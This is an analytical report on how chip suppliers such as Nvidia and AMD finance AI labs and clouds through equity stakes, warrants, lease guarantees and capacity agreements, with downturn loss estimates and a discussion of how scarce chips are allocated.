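Buying the shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million, which hardly affects the result. AMD has not published what it charges per gigawatt, but Nvidia's figures give a rough guide. The discount would be 21% if AMD charged the $25 billion that Nvidia estimates for its Blackwell generation, and 13% if it charged Nvidia's $40 billion for Vera Rubin.

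The $32 billion is a yardstick and not a forecast. If AMD's shares never rose above $200, they would miss the later targets and OpenAI would receive only some of the 160 million. If every portion vests, the discount depends on the share price at the time:

| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $32 billion | $5.3 billion |
| $400 | $64 billion | $10.7 billion |
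| $600 | $96 billion | $16.0 billion |

OpenAI therefore gets its largest discount if AMD does very well, which is also when AMD's shareholders can best afford it. AMD had about 1.6 billion shares when it made the deal, so the full warrant would give OpenAI about 9% of the enlarged company. Existing shareholders still gain if the deal raises AMD's value by more than 10%. Investors evidently expected it to, since AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement.

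AMD could have lowered its price instead, but that would have left it with less cash to make the chips, and other buyers would have asked for the same terms. The warrant also gives OpenAI a reason to make its software run well on AMD's chips, because better software helps AMD's share price. This may be valuable to AMD, since weaker software has long kept customers away. OpenAI can also sell the shares, or borrow against them, to help pay for later chips.

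In its letter of intent, Nvidia offered OpenAI almost twice as much support per gigawatt as AMD did, but Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares in return. AMD had a much smaller share of the market, so it lacked the bargaining power to ask for the same.

AMD has since granted Meta a warrant on similar terms. The February 2026 warrant covers up to 160 million shares and is also linked to six gigawatts of chips. If both warrants vest in full, the two customers will together have received about a sixth of AMD. With Anthropic, AMD chose to buy shares instead. In July it pledged to invest up to $5 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) describes AMD's purchase at the flotation as part of that pledge. The pledge was part of a hardware supply agreement, so AMD negotiated the investment and the chip order together.

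Nvidia, by contrast, receives warrants. In the quarter to July 2026, listed companies that it does not name gave it warrants with terms of three to five years, which Nvidia valued at $824 million. It has deferred most of the benefit instead of recording a gain immediately, which suggests that it still owes something in exchange. If these companies are customers, Nvidia has enough bargaining power to obtain equity from its buyers, whereas AMD gives equity to its buyers.

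### ASML's stake in Mistral

In September 2025 the Dutch lithography company ASML put €1.3 billion into the French lab Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round and received about 11% of the lab. The investment has little to do with selling more machines, since Mistral buys nothing from ASML's main business. If Mistral rents more chips, the money passes through a cloud company, a chip supplier and a manufacturer such as TSMC before any reaches ASML. A lab of Mistral's size would hardly change how many machines TSMC orders.

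ASML gets almost no extra chip profit to make up for a loss on its Mistral shares. Under the investment rule set out earlier, it therefore needs a return from the shares themselves or from Mistral's technology, which it planned to use, as Mistral's customer, in its machines and research.

Stanciuc reports that Nvidia joined a later Mistral round, which raised €3 billion in September 2026. Nvidia afterwards invested $10 billion in Anthropic's flotation, more than the whole Mistral round raised. A European lab can therefore have powerful shareholders and still receive far less of their money than an American one.

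### The size of Nvidia's portfolio

Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments on 26 July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. They made up 31% of its total assets. It had also promised, subject to conditions, to invest another $25 billion, including $18 billion by January 2027. It bought $42.4 billion of other companies' shares in the six months to July. Osmonbekov compares the $58.1 billion total for the nine months to October with the $61.2 billion that Nvidia spent buying back its own shares.

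The $99 billion is what the investments were worth in July, not what Nvidia paid for them. Dina reports that Nvidia's shares in Intel cost $5 billion and were worth $30 billion at the end of June. Intel makes processors and does not train frontier models, so Dina's headline is too broad when it describes the portfolio as shares of the companies that buy Nvidia's chips. The value of the holdings also changes quickly. The Intel and SpaceX holdings together were worth $51 billion at the end of June, but four weeks later all of Nvidia's listed and other marketable holdings were worth only about $48 billion. Either the shares had fallen or Nvidia had sold some.

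Kress told investors in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs alone. OpenAI's $30 billion would be about 60% of that. Nvidia's holdings in private companies of every kind were worth about $48 billion in July, including $9 billion of unrealised gains, so they had cost roughly $39 billion. The rest of Kress's figure could be the SpaceX shares, or money that Nvidia had promised but not yet paid.

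### What rights the shares carry

Anthropic's suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote, although even a shareholder with a few percent of a company can normally vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as mainly strategic business partners. The shares usually become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a supplier cannot use the votes itself.

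Votes would not give a supplier much power anyway. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors. Nvidia invested $10 billion when Anthropic went public, but it has no say over what Anthropic trains or when it releases a model.

OpenAI also keeps control away from its investors. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, and Nvidia's $30 billion bought roughly 3.5% of the company. ASML received more access to Mistral for much less money. Mistral gave ASML's finance chief a seat on its strategic committee, which advises management but doesn't run the company.

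Large investors in private companies often receive regular financial reports. These may add little to what a chip supplier already knows, because a lab has to discuss its needs with the supplier years in advance. The supplier can infer a good deal about the size of a lab's future training runs from an order for two gigawatts of chips. Financial reports could still show things that orders do not, such as how soon the lab will run out of money.

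None of these shareholdings appears to make a lab use only one supplier's chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs among Anthropic's hardware. Anthropic says it can move work between them according to price and performance. Nvidia negotiated for exclusivity separately, in the Ohio guarantee.

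A supplier can gain influence by attaching conditions to money it has not yet paid. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Under Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, a delay in installing chips would also have delayed the next payment. Both arrangements reward faster growth. A supplier could make payments depend on safety tests instead, but none of the published terms described here does so.

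Once a supplier has paid for its shares in a lab, it mainly gains or loses with the lab's success. This may still affect its decisions, because leaving the lab short of chips would lower the value of those shares. The effect is probably small for Nvidia and Anthropic. If a shortage cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Nvidia would lose about $1 billion on the shares it bought at the flotation, less than 1% of its revenue in the October quarter.

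### Do suppliers buy their own demand?

Dina reports that Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, has described Nvidia's investments as overreach. James Kisner, the analyst who described Nvidia as doubly exposed, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse it of generating its own demand. Kress had already rejected that charge in August, arguing that the investments were a small fraction of the cash Nvidia expected to generate, that the labs would become the largest technology companies in history, and that Nvidia's equity returns would be excellent.

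Kress's point about size depends on what the investments are compared with. Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October was about $294 billion, and the $58.1 billion it spent on shares in other companies equalled 20% of that. Some of that money went to companies that buy few chips. The investments were a much larger share of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. Kress said that Nvidia had returned 60% of its free cash flow to shareholders in the first half of the year. Buybacks and dividends came to about $46 billion, which implies free cash flow of about $77 billion. Nvidia's investments in those six months equalled 55% of that. Her claim covered only the labs and may have covered a longer period, but Nvidia's investments as a whole are no longer small relative to the cash it generates.

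She also said Nvidia expects labs that need help from its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year, a figure that supports both sides. At the 70% growth she forecast in August, that would be roughly $180 billion of sales, more than three times what Nvidia has invested in labs so far. The labs will therefore have to find most of the money elsewhere. But a quarter of Nvidia's sales would go to customers that, by its own account, need its support, which includes guarantees as well as shares.

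Whether a supplier's investment creates demand for chips depends on who else would have provided the money. Anthropic's IPO had plenty of other buyers. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports of about $400 billion in institutional orders for an offering that first raised $81.3 billion. Investors often ask for more shares than they expect to receive, so real demand for the shares was lower, but it probably far exceeded the suppliers' $26 billion. Nvidia's purchase is therefore unlikely to have added much to Anthropic's chip budget.

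The charge is stronger in OpenAI's case. Nvidia committed $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion of the $110 billion February round, so nearly three-quarters of the money came from companies that sell or rent accelerators. Few other investors could have replaced $80 billion in a private round. Without that money, OpenAI might have raised less or accepted a lower valuation, and would then have had less to spend on computing.

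Some of the investments have done very well so far. Funding-round valuations and the flotation price imply that Anthropic's shares roughly tripled in value between February and November 2026. Nvidia's later results were more modest, with a net gain on shares of $1.8 billion in the October quarter, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings. Valuations of private labs are weaker evidence than market prices, because they come from funding rounds in which Nvidia is a large buyer. Nvidia also could not have sold quickly in a crisis, since in July temporary restrictions on sale covered $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held.

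Kress also argued that the risk is limited because other customers can use a failed lab's chips. This is a good argument if one lab fails during a shortage, when others are waiting for capacity, but a much weaker one if demand for AI falls generally, because Nvidia would then be competing for new users with every other owner of idle chips.

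## Guarantees, leases and promises to buy unused capacity

A chip supplier can give a lab cash by buying its shares, but a lab that wants a data center also has to convince a landlord that it will still be paying rent in 15 or 20 years. The supplier can help by promising to pay the rent if the lab does not. This guarantee costs the supplier little at first and may never cost more, unless its customers start to fail.

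### Why labs and AI clouds need someone else's credit

A developer usually builds a data center with borrowed money and repays the loan from the rent, so its lenders look closely at whether the tenant can pay. Rating agencies grade large borrowers by how likely they are to repay, and call the safer grades "investment grade". Many insurers and pension funds hold mostly investment-grade debt, so a developer whose tenant has such a rating can borrow from the largest pool of lenders at the lowest interest rates. Microsoft has an investment-grade rating, but OpenAI, Anthropic and most AI clouds do not.

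Their weak credit could also limit Nvidia's growth, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the quarter to July 2026. The company expects hyperscalers to keep arranging their own land, power and buildings.

Interest rates give an idea of how much good credit saves a borrower. 虎嗅网's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), a Chinese analysis of data center debt, reports that the rate on loans with GPUs as collateral has fallen from 15% to 5.9%. On a $10 billion loan, that cuts yearly interest from $1.5 billion to $590 million. Supplier support may explain only part of the fall, since lenders have also gained experience with this kind of collateral.

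A supplier can also be a well-informed lender, because it can see things about a customer that a bank learns later, if at all. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out that a supplier can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing.

### The forms of support

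Nvidia uses its own credit in several ways. The October amounts below are those that Kress gave investors in November, as Osmonbekov reports.

| Form of support | What Nvidia promises | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | To pay certain bills if a customer defaults | $118 billion (October 2026) |
| Capacity agreement | To rent computing that an AI cloud has not sold | $32 billion (October 2026) |
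| Lease for a third party | To rent a data center until another company takes it over | $20 billion (July 2026) |
| Longer payment terms | To wait for payment after delivering chips | 90 days to one year |
| Residual-value support | To cover part of the shortfall if used GPUs sell for too little | Up to 25% on some projects |

Nvidia's first lease guarantees covered up to $3.5 billion of data center rent for AI clouds as of July. The clouds had put $712 million into escrow to cover part of any loss. Excluding the larger Ohio guarantee described below, the total had nearly quadrupled to about $13 billion by October.

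Nvidia says it offers longer payment terms only to investment-grade buyers with large projects, which are the customers that need credit least. At 5% interest, a year's delay on $10 billion of chips saves the buyer about $500 million. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in late July, about 60 days of sales at that quarter's pace, so most evidently pay well within a year of delivery.

The $20 billion of leases are riskier for Nvidia than a guarantee of the same size, because Nvidia owes the rent even if no customer defaults. It expects to pass the leases on to other companies, but it has to pay the rent until it does. The leases run for about 15 years and should begin between early 2027 and early 2029.

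### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build data centers there and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover part of OpenAI's payments if OpenAI defaults, up to a total of $105 billion. Reportedly, the guarantee will help SB Energy sell bonds to pay for construction, and Nvidia is also making a $1.5 billion equity investment.

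The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of IT load, the power that reaches the computing equipment. SB Energy will build the site in nine phases and expects to finish the first in the year ending January 2029. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins, and its exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays. The guarantee covers defined parts of the rent and power bills, not the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. Spread evenly over 20 years, the cap comes to about $1.2 billion a year per gigawatt.

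Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If OpenAI misses its rent and Nvidia has to pay, OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia, but it may not have the money to do so.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. This matters because OpenAI also buys from AMD and has designed its own chip. Accelerators go out of date long before a 20-year lease ends, so exclusivity could bring Nvidia several rounds of sales for the same buildings. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the campus grows. On the same terms per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion to the cap.

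### What the guarantee might cost

A lender estimates the average cost of a guarantee by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money it would lose and the amount at risk. Suppose that OpenAI has a 10% chance of defaulting and that Nvidia would then lose half of the capped amount, perhaps because SB Energy finds another tenant for the rest:

10% × 50% × $105 billion = $5.25 billion

Both percentages are illustrative. The profit on the chips is much larger. At Nvidia's latest estimate of $40 billion in sales per gigawatt, and a gross margin of 72%:

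4.25 × $40 billion = $170 billion of sales

72% × $170 billion = about $122 billion of gross profit

The expected loss is therefore about 4% of the gross profit from filling the site once. As with share purchases, only sales that Nvidia would otherwise have missed should count. On these assumptions, the guarantee pays for itself if such sales make up a little more than 4% of the site's total, which is a low threshold when OpenAI has other suppliers.

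Nvidia's guarantee covers rent and power bills but not the chips. OpenAI, or a company that rents to it, still has to pay roughly $170 billion for the Nvidia equipment, which is more than the amount Nvidia has guaranteed.

Nvidia's gain or loss also depends on the order of events. If the nine phases are equal, each adds about $11.7 billion to Nvidia's exposure and $13.6 billion to its gross profit, so Nvidia could make a small gain on a phase even if OpenAI paid for the chips and then never paid any rent. Nvidia would do worst if a building opened, the lease began and OpenAI failed before buying the chips. An early failure would limit Nvidia's losses, because Nvidia owes nothing on phases whose leases have not begun.

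The estimate of $5.25 billion is probably too low because it treats default as unrelated to demand for AI. OpenAI is most likely to default when that demand has fallen short of expectations, and other tenants would then be hard to find. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slump, and that OpenAI defaults in half of all slumps but never otherwise. Its overall chance of default is still 10%. But if Nvidia loses 80% of the capped amount in a slump instead of 50%, the expected loss rises to $8.4 billion. Once a slump has begun, the expected loss is $42 billion, and Nvidia's chip sales would be falling at the same time.

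A different simplification makes the estimate too high. Nvidia's exposure on the early phases will start to shrink before the last phase opens, so the amount at risk may never reach $105 billion.

### Buying what an AI cloud cannot sell

An AI cloud company has to buy its chips before it knows who will rent them. Nvidia began to take on part of this risk with CoreWeave, in which it now owns about 10%. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Under the order, Nvidia must until April 2032 buy any capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to other customers.

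Nvidia introduced a broader version of the arrangement in the quarter ending in July 2026. An AI cloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The AI cloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who will pay more. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers take the capacity or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. If the AI cloud meets certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of what those other customers pay.

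The agreement works like a minimum price. Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay $70 million a month for a group of servers. If another customer offers $100 million, the AI cloud takes that offer and Nvidia pays nothing. If the market price falls to $50 million, the AI cloud keeps renting to Nvidia, which pays $20 million more than the computing is worth. A bank can lend against the $70 million because Nvidia, whose credit is strong, has promised it. Nvidia accepts the risk of losses in a weak market in exchange for chip sales now and perhaps some rental income in a strong one.

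Nvidia's commitments under these agreements fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October. Its July schedule showed no payments due before February 2027, so scheduled payments do not explain the drop. Outside customers may have taken some of the capacity, as Nvidia hopes they will, or the contracts may have changed. Nvidia can use some unsold capacity to train its own models, so it would not lose the full amount even if no customers appeared.

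### Outside capital and the price of used GPUs

Nvidia's balance sheet is too small to finance everything its customers want to build. In August 2026 it signed memoranda of understanding with several large investors, who would set up independent funds to provide more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The named investors are Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. They would judge each project and supply the money, while Nvidia could choose to support part of the chips' resale value.

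Lenders worry about resale value because GPUs lose value quickly. Suppose a fund buys $10 billion of GPUs, rents them out for four years and then needs to sell them for $2.5 billion to earn its planned return. If they sell for only $1 billion, the fund is $1.5 billion short. If Nvidia had guaranteed the $2.5 billion, it would pay the difference. MacroMicro, an economic data site, puts Nvidia's support at up to 25% for certain projects. If that means 25% of the purchase price, as in this example, support for all $500 billion would expose Nvidia to at most $125 billion. The real figure should be far lower, because Nvidia has offered limited support for only a portion of specific projects.

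Nvidia makes old GPUs less valuable every time it releases a better one. Guaranteeing their resale value therefore gives it some reason to keep its software running well on older chips, and makes a very large improvement in the next generation slightly less profitable. MacroMicro also reports that the exchange operator CME plans futures contracts tied to the cost of computing, which would let lenders protect themselves against falling rental prices without relying on Nvidia.

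The $500 billion is still mostly a plan. Nvidia warns that the memoranda may not lead to final agreements, and people familiar with the effort said in November that no money had yet been paid out, according to 董. Investors had begun to doubt the plan after Huang, who had brought the firms together, resigned. His return removes that doubt but doesn't commit anyone to lend.

### The Federal Reserve on circular financing

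The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 was the first to give this kind of financing its own section. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed counted commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including residual-value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

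These sums do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The Federal Reserve warns against adding them to debt, partly because it has not discounted them, so a dollar of rent due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees would be about 4% of the total. The hyperscalers account for most of the rest and use similar methods. Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives the example of Hyperion, a Meta data center project that borrowed $27.3 billion while Meta recorded an investment of $2.37 billion.

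*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's account of circular financing, in which GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs used as collateral so that AI companies can borrow to buy them. The GPU makers and hyperscalers that support smaller companies' debt often buy shares in them too. If a customer fails, the supplier then sells fewer chips, its shares in that customer lose value and it has to honour its guarantee. The Federal Reserve concludes that these GPU makers and hyperscalers may be much more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

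Other investors are also at risk. Lichtenberg reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt, and that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and related lenders. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said this could worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

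The overlap between investors and suppliers is common across the industry. Frost and colleagues examined 972 investment relationships between AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Companies that also traded with each other accounted for 16.1% of the deals but 46.4% of their value, and in most such relationships the investor was the supplier. The 46.4% figure probably overstates the money involved, because Frost and colleagues counted the whole funding round even if the supplier had contributed only a small part.

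Circular financing also makes demand harder to judge, a concern the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises about AI companies in general. A 20-year lease normally shows that both tenant and landlord expect the tenant to need the building and be able to pay for it. With a supplier's guarantee, the landlord can sign even if it has doubts about the tenant. The Ohio leases are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants and what Nvidia will support, but weaker evidence that users will pay enough to cover the rent.

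### Lucent and Nortel

Telecom equipment makers tried something similar in the late 1990s. Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel lent money to young phone and internet companies, which used it to buy Lucent and Nortel equipment. The table compares these promises to lend with Nvidia's guarantees and capacity agreements. Nvidia's annual revenue in the table is its October-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

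| Company | Credit promised to customers | Yearly revenue | Credit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | About $8 billion | $34 billion | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | About $3 billion | $30 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | $150 billion | $463 billion | 32% |

When investors stopped funding the young telecom companies, many of them failed. Over the next two years, Lucent's sales from its continuing businesses fell by more than half and Nortel's by almost two-thirds. The lost sales hurt Lucent more than the roughly $2 billion it set aside in 2001 for customers that could not pay.

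Lucent's loans to one of its customers, Winstar, show how lending can distort a supplier's judgement. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to businesses. In 2001 Lucent refused to advance more money, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy owing Lucent about $700 million. A court later found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar take equipment it did not yet need, which let Lucent record sales sooner. The judge ordered Lucent to return, with interest, almost $190 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it collapsed.

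Nvidia is in a much stronger position than Lucent was. Telecom companies laid far more fibre than anyone used, whereas AI chips are scarce and customers are waiting for them. Hyperscalers also provide more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue, and they can pay with money from their own businesses. 樊 reports that the Federal Reserve draws the same contrast with the telecom boom but adds that hyperscalers' strong cash flow limited their need for debt only until this year.

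Lucent struggled to generate cash even as its sales grew. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) reports that today's chipmakers fund their expansion internally, while the companies that build data centers rely more on debt. Nvidia has begun to borrow more, issuing $25 billion of bonds in June 2026. But its long-term debt of $32 billion in July was less than half the free cash flow it had generated in the previous six months.

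Nvidia's promises are riskier than Lucent's loans in other ways. Lucent spread its loans over many customers, while OpenAI alone accounts for almost 90% of the amount Nvidia has guaranteed. The Ohio guarantee also runs for decades, far longer than a typical equipment loan. Fibre from 2000 could still carry traffic many years later, after new owners had bought it cheaply, but a GPU from 2026 will probably be worth very little by 2036.

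### Losses in a downturn

董 reports that eight listed companies in which Nvidia owns shares lost a combined $820 billion of market value in the weeks after Nvidia's own share price peaked on 6 October 2026. SpaceX and Intel accounted for most of the fall. The $820 billion is the loss to all shareholders. Nvidia's stakes in the eight companies were worth a little over $48 billion on 30 September, so a 10% fall in their value would cost it about $4.8 billion.

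Nvidia's revenue was still growing quickly, so the fall in share prices did not reflect weak chip sales. But borrowing costs for AI companies rose sharply over the same weeks. These higher costs could eventually reduce chip orders, and in the meantime they make labs and AI clouds more dependent on Nvidia's support.

A severe slump would cause several losses at once. The example below assumes that all nine Ohio phases have opened and that Nvidia's other exposures are the same size as in 2026.

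| Source of loss | Assumption | Loss before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Revenue is half its October pace for a year | $173 billion of gross profit |
| Ohio guarantee | OpenAI defaults and Nvidia loses 80% of the cap | $84 billion |
| Shares in other companies | Holdings of $99 billion lose half their value | $50 billion |
| AI cloud agreements | Nvidia pays for half the capacity and cannot use it | $16 billion |

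In this case, support for other companies would cost Nvidia $150 billion, almost as much as the lost chip sales. The losses would be spread over more than one year, since Nvidia could owe the rent and cloud payments over a long period. The example leaves out parts and factory capacity that Nvidia has already promised to buy. According to 董, Nvidia's total commitments reached $518 billion in October, up from about $85 billion a year earlier.

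If a slump came in 2027, Nvidia would owe nothing on the Ohio leases, because none will have begun. By the early 2030s it could owe a great deal, unless OpenAI had earned a good credit rating, which would end the guarantee. Nvidia's risk will therefore last longest if OpenAI remains a weak borrower.

MacroMicro likens Nvidia to an "AI Federal Reserve" because Nvidia's guarantees reassure lenders. Unlike a central bank, Nvidia can't create money in a crisis and would have to pay from profits that the crisis had reduced. Kress told investors in November that Nvidia closely examines each customer's strength and plans before helping to finance a data center. In a slump, fewer customers would pass that examination, and labs could lose access to new guarantees when lenders were also pulling back.

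## Who gets chips when there are not enough

A lab or cloud company that has the money and the building still has to get the chips. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next fiscal year while telling investors that demand for its AI chips was growing by 100%. At those rates, if supply and demand had matched at the start, Nvidia could fill 85% of its orders a year later. Nvidia has since raised the forecast to about 75%. Some of that revenue growth will come from higher prices, so the shortfall in chips could be larger than these figures suggest.

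### Why a supplier rations instead of raising its price

A seller with too many orders can raise its price until orders match supply. Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips, charges $100 for each, and has orders for 150. If buyers spend the same total at any price, raising the price to $150 cuts orders to 100. If each chip costs $25 to make, the increase raises gross profit from $7,500 to $12,500, so a supplier that keeps its price at $100 gives up $5,000.

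According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia does give up some of this money. He told Patel that the company never sells to the highest bidder and that its quoted prices hold even if demand "goes through the roof". He said he wanted customers to be able to depend on Nvidia. That dependability has commercial value because customers plan data centers two or three years ahead, and they would have to budget for the worst case if prices could jump before delivery. A customer that had paid a shortage price would also have more reason to design its own chip.

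An auction would also send chips to the richest bidders, which would mostly be hyperscalers, several of which make competing chips. Smaller clouds might get nothing and close, so a supplier that wants many buyers in five years has to keep them in business during the shortage. Large price rises would also attract competition authorities, some of which have already asked how Nvidia allocates its chips.

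Nvidia can honor the prices it has quoted and still charge more for each new generation of chips. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Cloud companies can charge whatever rent the market will bear, so those that receive Nvidia's chips collect part of the money it forgoes.

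Rationing gives the supplier power that an auction would not. In the example, a buyer pays $100 for a chip that would sell for $150, so the supplier is in effect giving $50 per chip to the buyers it chooses. If buyers could get as many chips as they wanted at $150, they would have little reason to worry about offending the supplier.

Scarcity can also help the leading supplier, because a buyer with a fixed amount of electricity wants the chip that does the most work per watt. 3DTested's *Nvidia CEO Huang declares 'I love constraints' amid ongoing component shortage* reports that Huang argued at a press conference that a lack of options pushes customers towards the best product, by which he meant Nvidia's.

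### Dividing 100 chips among three buyers

Suppose the supplier has 100 chips, and buyers A, B and C order 90, 40 and 20. The simplest way to divide the chips is pro rata, which gives everyone the same fraction of their order. Orders total 150, so each buyer gets two-thirds of its order, which rounds to 60, 27 and 13 chips.

Pro rata division encourages buyers to order more than they need. If A doubles its order to 180, total orders rise to 240 and A gets 75 chips, while B gets 17 and C gets 8. A has gained 15 chips although its needs haven't changed. B and C can respond by doubling their own orders, which returns everyone to 60, 27 and 13. But the supplier now has orders for 300 chips from buyers who need 150, and if it expands to match the orders, it will build twice the capacity they need.

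A deposit makes it more expensive for customers to exaggerate how many chips they need. Nvidia received $15.6 billion of advance payments from customers in the six months to July 2026, up from $7.5 billion a year earlier. The increase alone does not show that Nvidia has tightened its terms, because its sales also roughly doubled and some of the payments may come from customers with weak credit.

A supplier can use other rules, and the table applies them to the same three buyers.

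| Rule | A (orders 90) | B (orders 40) | C (orders 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 60 | 27 | 13 |
| Pro rata, after A doubles its order | 75 | 17 | 8 |
| First come, first served, if A orders first and B second | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ready data centers first, if A has power for only 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Smaller buyers first | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A first, the rest pro rata | 90 | 7 | 3 |

Giving priority to buyers whose data centers are ready puts the most chips to work, since a chip in a warehouse produces nothing and is soon out of date. Readiness is also harder to fake than an order. Buyers then compete for land and electricity, and a supplier can affect who wins by helping some customers obtain a site. Nvidia does this for OpenAI and several AI clouds by guaranteeing leases.

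Favouring particular customers gives the supplier more control. It may favour companies in which it owns shares, small buyers that will never design their own chips, or its largest customers, which it cannot risk losing. In the example, serving smaller buyers first produces the same deliveries as serving ready data centers first. An outsider who knew only how many chips each buyer received could not tell which rule the supplier had used. To find out, the outsider would need order dates and construction schedules, which companies rarely publish.

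### Nvidia's stated policy

Huang has described Nvidia's allocation as fair since at least February 2024, when investors asked how the company decided who came first. "We allocate fairly", he answered, adding that Nvidia tried to avoid "allocating unnecessarily", according to Fortune (2024). By that September he was talking openly about the strain. Fortune (2024) reported that customers saw every chip as an advantage over competitors who missed out, and that Huang had to divide the supply without damaging relations with any customer.

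Huang gave Patel a fuller account in April 2026. Nvidia and its customers first make forecasts together, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. Customers must then place purchase orders, which Nvidia fills first come, first served. If a customer's data center is not ready or lacks other parts, Nvidia may serve someone else first. He said Nvidia does this to keep its own production moving.

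The policy lets Nvidia use its judgement before the queue begins. Nvidia uses the forecasts to match supply with expected demand, so it may have decided much of the allocation by the time customers place their orders. A queue also suits companies that can commit billions of dollars years in advance, which a young lab can rarely do without a partner.

Nvidia has also denied that its investments affect who gets chips first. 3DTested reports that after Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a spokesperson said every customer would remain a top priority, "with or without any equity stake". Customers cannot check this, but Nvidia has a reason to keep the promise, because its many other customers would look harder for alternatives if they believed that OpenAI always came first.

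Huang also disputes a well-known story about the queue. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told analysts in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang told Patel that the two men did have dinner with him but didn't beg, and that they "just had to place an order". Ellison may have been joking or exaggerating, so the story is poor evidence of how Nvidia allocates chips, though it does suggest that even very rich buyers thought it worth talking to Huang in person.

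### CoreWeave and the AI clouds in 2023

The best-known case of apparent favouritism dates from 2023, when the H100 was Nvidia's newest GPU and large cloud providers could not get as many as they wanted. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, was among the first to rent them out. Nvidia bought shares in CoreWeave that year, and CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against the Nvidia chips it already had, which helped it buy more.

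Patel told Huang that Nvidia was known for steering scarce chips to CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda so that a few large clouds would not control the market. Huang rejected this. But earlier in the same interview, he had said that CoreWeave and similar AI clouds would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. When Patel then asked how this fit with Nvidia not propping up such companies, Huang answered that they come to Nvidia with a plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia helps them get started if they need investment.

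Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, takes the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that Huang finances AI clouds to create a "multipolar world" of buyers. Having more buyers would serve Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't prove Nvidia moved anyone up the queue, because CoreWeave could have received its chips early by ordering early and having space ready. Still, a new cloud company needed chips to rent out as well as money, so support that kept it in business probably included a dependable supply.

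If Nvidia aimed to keep chips away from the largest cloud companies, it only partly succeeded. Microsoft provided 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. Microsoft still got to use the chips, but it rented them from CoreWeave, which owned them.

### Buyers who waited, and claims of retaliation

Long waits are better documented than favouritism. eWeek's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chip Shortage* reported that Nvidia had sold out of Blackwell chips for the next 12 months and described conditions as grim for many potential customers. Such waits alone do not suggest unfair treatment, because late buyers wait in a shortage under any of the rules in the table.

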